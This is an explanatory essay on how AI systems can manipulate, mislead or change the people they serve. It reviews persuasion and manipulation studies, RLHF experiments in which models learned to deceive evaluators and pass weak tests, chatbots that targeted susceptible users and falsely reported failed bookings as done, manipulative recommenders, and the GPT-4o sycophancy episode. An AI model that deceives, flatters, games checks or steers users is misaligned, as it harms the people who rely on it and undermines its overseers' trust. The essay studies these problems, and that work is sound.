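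In one task, volunteers repeatedly chose between a square on the left and a square on the right. Each time they won, they saw a smiley face worth one cent. The adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards on each side, but it still got 157 volunteers to choose its target side 70% of the time, rather than the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. It mostly put rewards on the target side when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other side's rewards when the person was unlikely to find them. In one simulation, the person tended to go back to the target side after trying the other side and winning nothing, so the adversary learned to put a reward on the other side just after the person had left it.

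This worked because the adversary had a good model of its victims. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm, and it achieved only 58% against their simulated person.

In another task, volunteers had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could choose only the order of the symbols and had no information about each person's responses. The 139 volunteers who faced it averaged 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. Dezfouli and colleagues admit that this increase may seem modest, but argue that any change is an achievement in such a simple task.

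The experimenters also used a game of trust. In each of ten rounds, a volunteer received 20 units of money and could hand some of it to the adversary. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the adversary decided how much to give back. They used the same method to train two adversaries with different goals. One, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first to win trust, then cut its repayments sharply and gave back nothing in the last round. The other, trained to make the two players' total earnings equal, narrowed the gap between them.

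None of these adversaries had to make people want anything new. In the game with the squares, the volunteers wanted smiley faces throughout. Every reward they received was real, but the adversary gave them a misleading sample of where the rewards were.

### Pictures that shift perception

Small changes to pictures can influence people as well as classifiers. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues altered photographs to push neural networks towards a wrong label. In three experiments, each with nearly 400 participants, they showed two altered versions of one photograph, of an omelette for example, side by side with no time limit, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. In the most convincing experiment, they altered each version towards a different wrong label. Participants' choices between the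 same two pictures depended on which label the question mentioned, so they weren't just picking the sharper or less distorted picture.

The effect was reliable but very small. When no pixel had changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, participants chose the version the researchers predicted on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A neural network that the researchers had not used to make the alterations chose it on 85.3%. People were also rarely wrong about what a single altered picture showed, even when the changes were eight times larger. When forced to choose which of two omelettes looked more like a cat, they slightly favoured the one altered towards "cat", but they still recognised both as omelettes. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that someone could apply such a weak effect to very many people at once. They did not test whether it extends to judgements that matter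 more, such as whether a politician looks trustworthy.

A better model of human vision produced much larger effects. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used neural networks trained to resist adversarial examples. When they altered pictures to fool these networks, people's reports of what they saw changed strongly in the intended direction. The largest alterations were about a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, and random alterations of the same size had no effect. Participants saw each picture for at most 0.8 seconds. Gaziv and his co-authors call these short routes from one percept to another "wormholes", and they don't claim that every picture has one or that their networks find them all.

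It isn't clear that the people in this experiment made a mistake. If a few well-placed changes make a picture of one animal look like another, it may now be a picture of the other animal, in the only sense that matters for a picture. It is similarly unclear whether someone whose values change has made a mistake.

### Out-arguing people

Dai worried mainly about arguments, and there is now extensive evidence on these. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. Further training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and choosing the right instructions made them up to 27% more so. Tailoring messages to the individual and using larger models seemed to matter less. The effective methods worked by getting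 models to find and use information quickly. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that where these methods made a model more persuasive, they made it less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several current models with human persuaders to find out whether skilled people can do as well. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters picked the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned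 for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Average shift, compared with a chat about a neutral topic |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
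| AI (average of the first two studies) | 13.9 points |

The AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared completely when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write like one, with replies of about 50 words that arrived after a minute and a half. These limits cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted the size of the shift very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

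These conversations bear on the disagreement between Shah and Dai because they consisted largely of explicit argument. People had the chance to notice when something was wrong, but mostly they didn't. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. That supports Dai's view that explicit reasoning doesn't reliably alert people to a problem. The results give much less support to the idea of an argument that could convince anyone of anything. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, so about half held out against a very well-informed opponent. Human persuaders won over between 24% and 34%.

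The shifts also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants to rate the issues again, and 2,782 did. Among these participants, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up, though a decline that steep is unlikely to depend on the details of the analysis.

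It is easier to change someone's answer on a scale than to get them to give away money, so participants in a further experiment received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

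All of these participants had volunteered for online studies, and their partners were strangers. Many took part in several sessions, but in each study they discussed a given issue only once. Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain the effects or add to them. Marta's assistant is in the house every evening, so that question matters more for her than how far one 14-minute conversation can shift her views.

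### Manipulating and merely advocating

The AI systems in those experiments argued by giving information. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI that also used fear, guilt and false urgency would persuade people more effectively. The Google DeepMind study had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as getting someone to favour a risky investment fund. In one condition they told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In another they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A third group read cards that argued for one side, with no AI involved. Afterwards participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

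In the conversations about public policy, a second language model, acting as judge, found at least one of eight manipulative techniques in 30.3% of the AI's replies when the AI was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. Both versions of the AI changed more beliefs and got more people to sign petitions than the cards did, but the instruction to manipulate made no significant difference to what participants believed or did.

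The results differed on other subjects. In finance, where the AI was most effective, the two versions were equally good at getting people to switch sides and to stake money, though the manipulative version did more to strengthen views people already held. In health, the manipulative version got more people to switch than either the cards or the version that had only a goal. The goal-only version did worse than the cards at strengthening existing views, perhaps partly because the health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive. Participants in India responded differently from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a result from one country may not hold elsewhere.

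Some techniques may even backfire. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in the direction the AI was pushing, while disparaging other people and casting doubt on the person's surroundings were correlated with more. These correlations don't show that the techniques caused the difference, since the model may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade someone. Akbulut and colleagues also did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

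The policy result is awkward for designers because an assistant that simply advocated its hidden goal moved people just as far as one that used many more of the listed techniques. Removing those techniques would make an assistant more pleasant to talk to, and people have good reason to object to them whether or not they work, but it might not make the assistant any less able to steer people. The experiments measured a milder form of what Armstrong worried about, an AI that needs only gentle conversation to change people. Somebody told the AI what to argue for in these experiments, so they did not test whether training can give a model such a goal without anyone asking for it.

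### Opinions and values

The size of a shift does not show whether the influence was bad. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two experiments on conspiracy theories that illustrate this. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in such theories, in a study that followed participants for two months. In 2026 Costello and other co-authors reported that language models can also effectively persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. A scale that records only how far belief has moved would rate the two kinds of conversation alike. Most people would call the first helpful and the second harmful, but they would be relying on their views about whether the theories are true or how the AI argued, which the scale does not measure.

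These experiments changed which square people chose, what they saw in a picture, how far they agreed with a policy and how many pence they gave away. None of them shows a lasting change in what a person fundamentally cares about. Someone's opinion of a policy depends on their values and on their beliefs about what the policy would do, and a partner who makes 37 factual claims in a quarter of an hour is probably mostly changing those beliefs.

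The experiments therefore leave Dai's larger claim about values open. They tested brief contact, mostly about things people did not care deeply about, and were not designed to find out whether months of daily influence could replace people's basic values. Testing that directly would be hard to justify. Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds, supplements and charities because they did not think they could justify causing participants real harm. A study that tried to make people stop caring about their children or friends would be unethical even if it failed. Evidence about changes that deep will probably have to come from people who already use these systems every day, usually without a control group for comparison.

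## Checking whether trained models learn to steer the people who judge them

Training can lead a model to mislead people even when nobody has told it to, because training strengthens whatever behaviour wins approval, deserved or not.

Suppose Marta asks her assistant whether it has ordered more green paint, and the order has failed. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the reply varies. If the assistant admits that the order failed, Marta is annoyed and gives it a thumbs-down. If it tells her that the paint will come on Thursday, she can't check, so she gives it a thumbs-up. The developers collect thousands of ratings like hers, adjust the model to make replies like the popular ones more likely, release the new version and repeat the process. After a few rounds, the assistant routinely claims that failed orders went through. Nobody wanted it to lie, and it didn't need a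 plan to deceive her, because it produced the lie a few times by chance and the ratings reinforced it.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way of training on approval, developers first train a reward model to predict how people will rate a reply, then train the assistant to score well with that model. Some replies score well only because of quirks in the reward model, and people soon notice that these replies are bad. But because the reward model is trained on people's ratings, it may also have learned their weaknesses, such as trusting any argument that contains statistics. A reply that exploits a shared weakness will fool the people too.

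Either procedure can reward a model for misleading Marta about one order. Changing what she likes takes longer to increase approval, so training rewards it only if the model's earlier actions get credit for later approval. Recommender systems designed to keep people engaged over a long period are an obvious place to look for this.

### Recommenders that change their audience

A system that predicts what people will click on can raise its score by predicting better or by making people more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether engineers can prevent a system from changing people in this way by training it to maximize only its immediate score. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point now and raises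 it by a full point in the next round, so an agent that maximizes only its immediate score should always defect. Agents given simple training almost always defected.

The researchers then added population-based training, an automatic tuning method that trains many agents side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents in large populations now often cooperated. Cooperating raised an agent's own later rewards, so agents that happened to cooperate were scoring well when the method compared the agents and copied the best.

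Krueger and his co-authors also simulated a news site where showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the site's predictions accurate sooner, but the readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster too. This happened only among systems that predicted correctly more than 60% of the time. Among weaker systems, population-based training was associated with less change in the readers. Krueger and his co-authors stress that they designed the simulated readers to be changeable. They found that a routine change to the training method could make a system exploit this, even though its stated goal stayed the same.

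A simulated political feed produced a more recognisable strategy. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) had a recommender show each reader 30 posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing reader at first clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Drawing loosely on research into social media, they assumed that seeing posts from the other side makes people more loyal to their own, so each such post raised the reader's chance of clicking on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

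The recommender learned by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. With left-wing readers, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. This increased their appetite for left-wing posts, which the recommender could rely on afterwards. It exploited this effect with every type of reader except the centrist.

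This is steering in the full sense, because the recommender gave up clicks to change how the reader would behave later. But the simulated reader consisted of only three click probabilities, and the researchers had set up the simulation so that provocation would work. The experiment shows that an ordinary learning method will find an opportunity to steer if there is one, but it can't show how many such opportunities exist in a real feed.

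Kasirzadeh and Evans also offer a precise test for whether a recommender exploits its users. The test compares the recommender with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations could not affect preferences. If the two ever recommend different things in the same situation, the trained system is exploiting its influence. A researcher can switch off the influence and retrain the system in a simulation, but not with real users.

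### Answers that only look right

It is easier to test whether training a model leads it to mislead real people than whether it leads the model to change their tastes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked evaluators to judge work that a model produced before and after it was trained. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, using their own tests if they wished. The researchers knew the correct verdict in every case and paid evaluators more for reaching it.

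| Task, and what the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong work accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: a model of people's judgements on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: a model of people's general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

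The models' work was correct only slightly more often after training than before. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

The evaluators hadn't become careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and his co-authors trained a model on actual correctness instead, it got more answers right and misled people far less often when it was wrong, so the flawed reward caused the problem rather than training in general.

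Training made the models better at the things people check. Before training, a model might start out defending one answer and end up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and the evidence it invented sounded plausible. Its faulty programs were harder to read, but they could pass every test an evaluator wrote. The programming reward had encouraged this. Wen and colleagues had found in a pilot study that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing two. No human judged those programs during training, but the model later misled human evaluators.

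Each evaluator's belief about a particular answer or program changed, while their values stayed the same. The model wasn't flattering them, since they had no stake in either answer.

### Learning whom to mislead

The model in that experiment had no information about the person who would judge it. A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings can get such information, because users talk about themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models simulated all the users. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost every case, but within a few rounds it learned harmful behaviour that won approval.

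In one setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated the model highly if it supported them. In another, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. In both settings, the model learned to agree with users, however extreme their wishes or opinions were.

The model also learned to steer users in two other settings. In one, simulated users were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking. As training went on, the model told them less about the drawbacks, and they became much more likely to go ahead. Williams and his co-authors call this setting unrealistic because the simulated users enjoyed the harmful choice and then rated the model more highly. In the other, the model learned to report that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. Sometimes it discouraged the user from booking, for instance by asking whether they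 really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Since most people don't reward a chatbot for encouraging their addictions, the researchers also tried a mixed population. They described some users as dependent on the chatbot and easily led, and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The model still targeted susceptible users when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

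An assessor who looked at averages would miss this. Williams and colleagues tested their models on standard benchmarks for toxicity and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Scores often barely changed, and when 2% of users were susceptible, they matched the original model's. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. Filtering out conversations that a second model judged harmful stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

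Reading the model's reasoning did not help much either. When the model wrote out its thoughts before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so an assessor looking for malice would usually have found apparent concern instead.

These simulations show neither how many real people would reward such behaviour nor any lasting change in anyone's values. Both 2024 experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, so their percentages are weak evidence about today's assistants. Experience with products since then is better evidence of whether the problem matters outside the laboratory.

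### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

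OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its training. A user on its forum posted a passage from the company's explanation in the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). In the passage, OpenAI admits that it relied too heavily on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The resulting model was insincere and too supportive.

This case involved real users and real commercial pressure to please them. Most of the behavior OpenAI describes is agreement with users, although urging someone to act on impulse goes beyond agreement. OpenAI's explanation fits the simulations, but it is a company's diagnosis of its own product, and a few days of use could hardly show whether anyone's values had changed.

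### What people do with an assistant

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for this kind of harm in 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, during one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic. The paper counts a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

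A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A small Claude model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each type of harm. For example, the potential for distorting a user's view of reality was severe if the AI confirmed their delusion of persecution. The potential for distorting value judgements was severe if the user systematically left moral judgements to the AI, and the potential for distorting actions was severe if they left it many decisions across different parts of life.

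More than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. On a four-level scale, this is a loose standard of agreement, so the rates are best read as rough estimates.

Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two types were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any type was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. The researchers found no case in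 which someone had clearly adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs, but a single conversation would rarely show that.

The AI agreed with users much more often than it steered them. It rarely invented the false beliefs. Usually the user suggested one and asked for confirmation, the AI confirmed it emphatically, and the user built on it. People also asked the AI to decide who was in the right, or what to text someone, and seemed to use what it gave them. An assistant can do damage this way without pursuing any particular outcome for the person.

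Sharma and his co-authors then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Where there were signs of actual harm, users who had acted against their values or taken on judgements that weren't theirs gave lower ratings than average, probably because many of them had come to regret it. Users who had adopted false beliefs gave higher ratings than average.

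The share of rated conversations with potential for harm also rose over that year, most sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not trace the rise to a single cause. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the rise was gradual. The kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

If training simply copied these ratings, it would push models towards more such conversations. To see whether a current reward model does this, the researchers tested one trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering reply, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one up to 32 times, and used the reward model to pick the best answer. Choosing among more answers did not much change how common disempowering replies were. That is better than raw user ratings would suggest, but the reward model still offered little protection. The prompts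 were artificial, and picking the best of 32 answers applies much weaker pressure than full training.

About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which is relevant to the targeting that Williams and his co-authors found. Vulnerable users won't necessarily reward bad advice, but real users do include groups of roughly this size who tell the assistant about their troubles.

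### Ratings up, accuracy down

It is a warning sign if people like a model more after training while an independent measure of its help stays the same or gets worse. To check for this, an assessor can give the model questions with known answers before and after training, and ask people who don't know the answers to judge its replies. Approval should rise only as much as accuracy does. A rise in how often people accept wrong answers is even more revealing, because it means the model has become harder to judge. Asking people whether they felt misled is a poor substitute, since participants in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell.

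Many requests to an assistant have no known correct answer. For advice about a quarrel, or about how Marta should spend her evening, the assessor can ask again a week or a month later whether the person is glad they took it. The Claude ratings suggest that assessors need both to ask about regret and to check the facts. Some users regretted messages they had sent, but most who had adopted a false belief went on believing it, so only a check against the facts would expose the error. The assessor should also report the results separately for people who are isolated, distressed or dependent on the assistant, using conversations like those in the training data, because an average over everyone can hide a model that treats 2% of them badly.

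Ratings that recover after a bad patch need the same scrutiny. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe a mathematical model in which an assistant keeps an estimate M of its user's values V. At each step the estimate moves towards the user, and the assistant's influence pulls the user towards the estimate:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ) · M(t) + λ · V(t)

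V(t+1) = V(t) + α · (M(t) − V(t))

Here λ is how fast the assistant learns, and α is how strongly it influences the user. The full model also includes friends, experience and chance, but suppose only these two forces act, with λ at 0.1 and α at 0.2. If Marta's taste shifts by one unit and the assistant's estimate has not yet changed, the estimate will move a third of a unit toward her new taste, and her taste will move two-thirds of a unit back toward the estimate. In the model, how much people use the assistant depends only on how closely M matches V, so Marta's use would dip and then recover. From the usage figures, it would look as if the assistant had learned her new taste, although most of the gap closed because her taste moved back.

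Tomašev and colleagues assumed this influence, so their model is not evidence that trained assistants exert it. But it describes a case that the other checks could also miss. If Marta has settled happily into what the assistant expected of her, she has no false belief to correct and may never regret the change.

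## Why behaviour alone cannot show who has been hacked

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether Marta's assistant has hacked her. The investigator has a complete record of what she has done and can predict perfectly what she would do in any situation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that even this information would not be enough, because the same behaviour fits every possible account of what she wants.

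### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts. The reward function R represents what the person wants. The *planner* p turns those wants into behaviour, so it contains all of the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's policy π:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only the person's behaviour, π. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with the person if together they produce exactly that behaviour. This condition is easy to meet. In an invented example, Marta can ask for tea or cola every afternoon, and she asks for tea.

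| How Marta chooses | Value of tea | Value of cola | What she asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes what she values most | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Takes what she values least | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Asks for tea regardless of what she values | 0 | 0 | Tea |

Most people would assume the first row is correct. In the second, Marta dislikes tea and is perfectly bad at getting what she wants. In the third, she has no preference and asks for tea automatically. The third planner would still make her ask for tea if she had a passion for cola, because it ignores the reward function. This is the whole proof of the paper's first theorem, that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

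Researchers already knew that behaviour does not fully determine a reward function. Doubling every number in R changes none of the person's choices, but that ambiguity is harmless. Other ambiguities disappear if one can watch a rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity between p and R remains no matter how many environments one watches the person in, because a different planner can always account for the new behaviour.

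Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and others to show that, whatever the AI does, there is some reward function under which its results fall short of the best possible by at least half the largest shortfall that any policy could have. If nothing rules that reward function out, the AI may be serving Marta very badly.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists constantly face absurd explanations that fit the data. Infinitely many curves pass through the same points on a graph, and scientists usually draw a simple one. The same preference for simplicity, known as Occam's razor, might seem to rule out the explanation that Marta hates tea.

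Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. Some pair of planner and reward function is the simplest that fits Marta's behaviour. A short extra program applies that planner to that reward function to produce her policy. Another short program turns the policy into a planner that follows it regardless of the reward function, and adds a reward function that is zero everywhere. This new pair fits her behaviour equally well, but under it Marta wants nothing. Describing it takes only slightly more code than describing the simplest pair, and the extra code doesn't grow with the complexity of her behaviour.

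The same method produces a Marta who wants only to do exactly what she does at each moment, and always succeeds. Reversing the signs of both parts produces a Marta who hates everything she does and always fails to avoid it. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

The intended pair is probably more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an anchoring experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account of those people has to treat this influence as a bias, specify its size, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. These details are unnecessary if we assume that people simply want to do what they do.

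The paper argues this point but does not prove it. If Marta's brain really does contain wants and a separate mechanism for pursuing them, the intended pair could be part of the shortest program for her behaviour, even if that pair is very complicated. But someone would still have to identify which part of the program was the wants. And for any reasonable pair (p, R), the pair with both signs reversed is about as simple, so we cannot use simplicity to determine whether Marta loves or hates tea.

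### What the policy says about interventions

A person's policy also covers what they would do after propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. Suppose Marta asks for tea when the assistant leaves her alone and for cola after it intervenes in some way. This behaviour rules out the possibility that she always prefers tea and always chooses rationally, because she would then still ask for tea after the intervention.

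But it leaves at least two other readings. In the first, Marta loves tea throughout, and the intervention was an *override*, an AI action that replaces a person's normal way of choosing with another. In the second, she chose rationally both times, because she always wanted tea if left alone and cola after the intervention. Armstrong and Mindermann call a reward function that switches like this "twisted".

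It is also possible that the intervention helped Marta. Perhaps she had wanted cola for years and asked for tea because her mother would have disapproved of cola. Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a button marked X, and then presses a different one. Pressing X could represent coercive brain surgery, a change in what gives the agent pleasure, or release from tiresome social obligations.

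The same behaviour can fit different values, which call for different actions by the AI. *Using the p r model to detect over writing human values* describes an AI that can secretly inject someone with heroin. Without the injection the person chooses a feast, and after it they choose more heroin. If they want genuine enjoyment, the feast scores 1/2 and the heroin 0, so the injection overrides their wishes and the AI should leave them alone. If they have a twisted reward function, which counts enjoyment when there is no injection and raw pleasure after one, more heroin scores 1 and the AI should inject them. One could even say that the person always wanted opiates and that the lack of an injection stops them from choosing well.

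An AI that is unsure which reading is right may weigh them by expected reward. With these numbers, it would inject the person only if it gave the twisted reading a probability above one half. If heroin counted for 100 on that reading, any probability above 0.5% would be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that an AI may act on an unlikely reading if the reward on that reading is large enough, which gives the AI another reason to create an engineered fanatic.

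More precisely, they say that, given a compatible pair, the AI overrides R when it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour does badly by R. This definition can describe an override but cannot detect one, because R has to be supplied separately. A related test is whether the person would have behaved the same way whatever they had wanted. Someone who was merely incompetent would fail differently if they had different goals. But nobody can change what Marta wants and observe the result, so this test cannot detect an override either, and its answer depends on the planner the investigator has assumed.

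Marta does worse by her own reward function, R, whenever she is forgetful or impulsive, so the definition also counts an assistant as overriding her if it could make her perfectly rational and doesn't. An AI that maximised R would therefore have an incentive to take decisions away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet capture ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination.

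So whether the Marta who asks for cola counts as hacked depends on an assumption that we cannot infer from her behaviour. The tests for riggable learning do not provide it either, since they take a learning process as given. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative assumptions*. *Normative assumptions regret* explains that they are part of the definition of what the person wants, not just a means of discovering it.

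### Looking inside the brain

An investigator could also look at how Marta's brain produces her choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this can help. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only four tens could beat. She calls his bet. She might do this because she wants his money and judges from her cards that she will probably win. Or she might want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and call because his confident manner convinces her that he has the four tens. She would call in either case, but if we could read the procedure in her head, we could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

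This works only if we know what the parts of the procedure mean. In the example, the steps have names such as "card estimate", but neurons have no labels.

*Anchoring vs taste a model* gives a possible example of a useful assumption about the parts. In one scenario, someone watches a film in which a wheel stops at £0.01 or £100, then offers £1 or £3 respectively for a bar of chocolate. In the other, the film shows whether the bar contains nuts, and the person again offers £1 or £3 depending on what it shows. The behaviour has the same form, but most of us would call the first a bias and the second a taste. Suppose one part of the person models the situation and passes on what it considers important to another part, which sets the price. It passes on whether the bar contains nuts, but not the number on the wheel. If we assume that whatever it leaves out is irrelevant to what the person wants,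 the wheel's influence counts as a bias.

A drug that acted on Marta's choice without going through her picture of the world would count as a bias under this rule. Propaganda might look more like a taste, because it changes what she considers important. Mr. B.'s surgeons knew where his electrodes were and when they were on, but that doesn't tell us whether his love of Johnny Cash was really his.

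### Judgements people share

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Hardly anyone thinks that people truly value paying more for chocolate after seeing a large number. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, since their theorem applies to humans too. An AI could borrow these assumptions, which would help a great deal. For example, nearly everyone would say that secretly injecting someone with heroin overrides what they want.

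People disagree about how many assumptions it would need. A commenter on Armstrong's informal version of the argument gave the example of picking up a knife and making a sandwich with it. He argued that a reward function on which he would rather have stabbed himself is obviously wrong, so a few such examples should rule out most of the absurd alternatives. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to rule out, but a great many remain, and excluding enough of them amounts to writing the right one by hand. The commenter wasn't convinced. Neither had tested how many examples a real learning system would need, and the theorem doesn't rule out that a few would be enough, provided that someone supplies the judgement that the commenter didn't want to stab himself.

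People's judgements about behaviour also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a study by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about which choice in a betting puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Someone who relies on shared judgements therefore has to decide whose judgements count and when to ask. Agreement is likely to be weakest for unfamiliar kinds of influence, such as that of an assistant that has spent every evening with someone for a year. If the assistant also talks to the judges, it can influence them.

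### The person's own complaint

If the effect wears off and Marta complains about having asked for cola, her complaint seems to be good evidence of an override. *Normative assumptions regret* examines what such evidence adds. In its example, someone receives a sword or an iPhone at random, and says they are happy if they get the sword or unhappy if they get the phone. If we assume that expressions of regret are truthful, we learn that they prefer the sword.

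Even then, the person could be someone who wants the sword, also wants to lie about it, and botches the lie. Watching them try to get swords over many trials makes this less plausible. If their efforts consistently match what they later say, the simplest explanation is that they are mostly rational. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help on its own, but it does once we assume that the complaints are true.

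But people's thanks and complaints aren't always sincere. People thank a relative for a present they dislike, and one commenter imagined someone who regrets every choice they make. Asking people when their regret is genuine would help only if we assume their answers are correct. An AI that relied on regret alone might also simply try to prevent regret.

The difficulty is worse with a hacked person. A lasting override would leave Marta with nothing to complain about, and could even make her regret the years she had wasted on tea. We can treat her complaint about the cola as decisive, and her later complaint about the tea as a symptom of the hack, only if we have already decided which version of Marta to believe.

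### Estimating preferences and biases together

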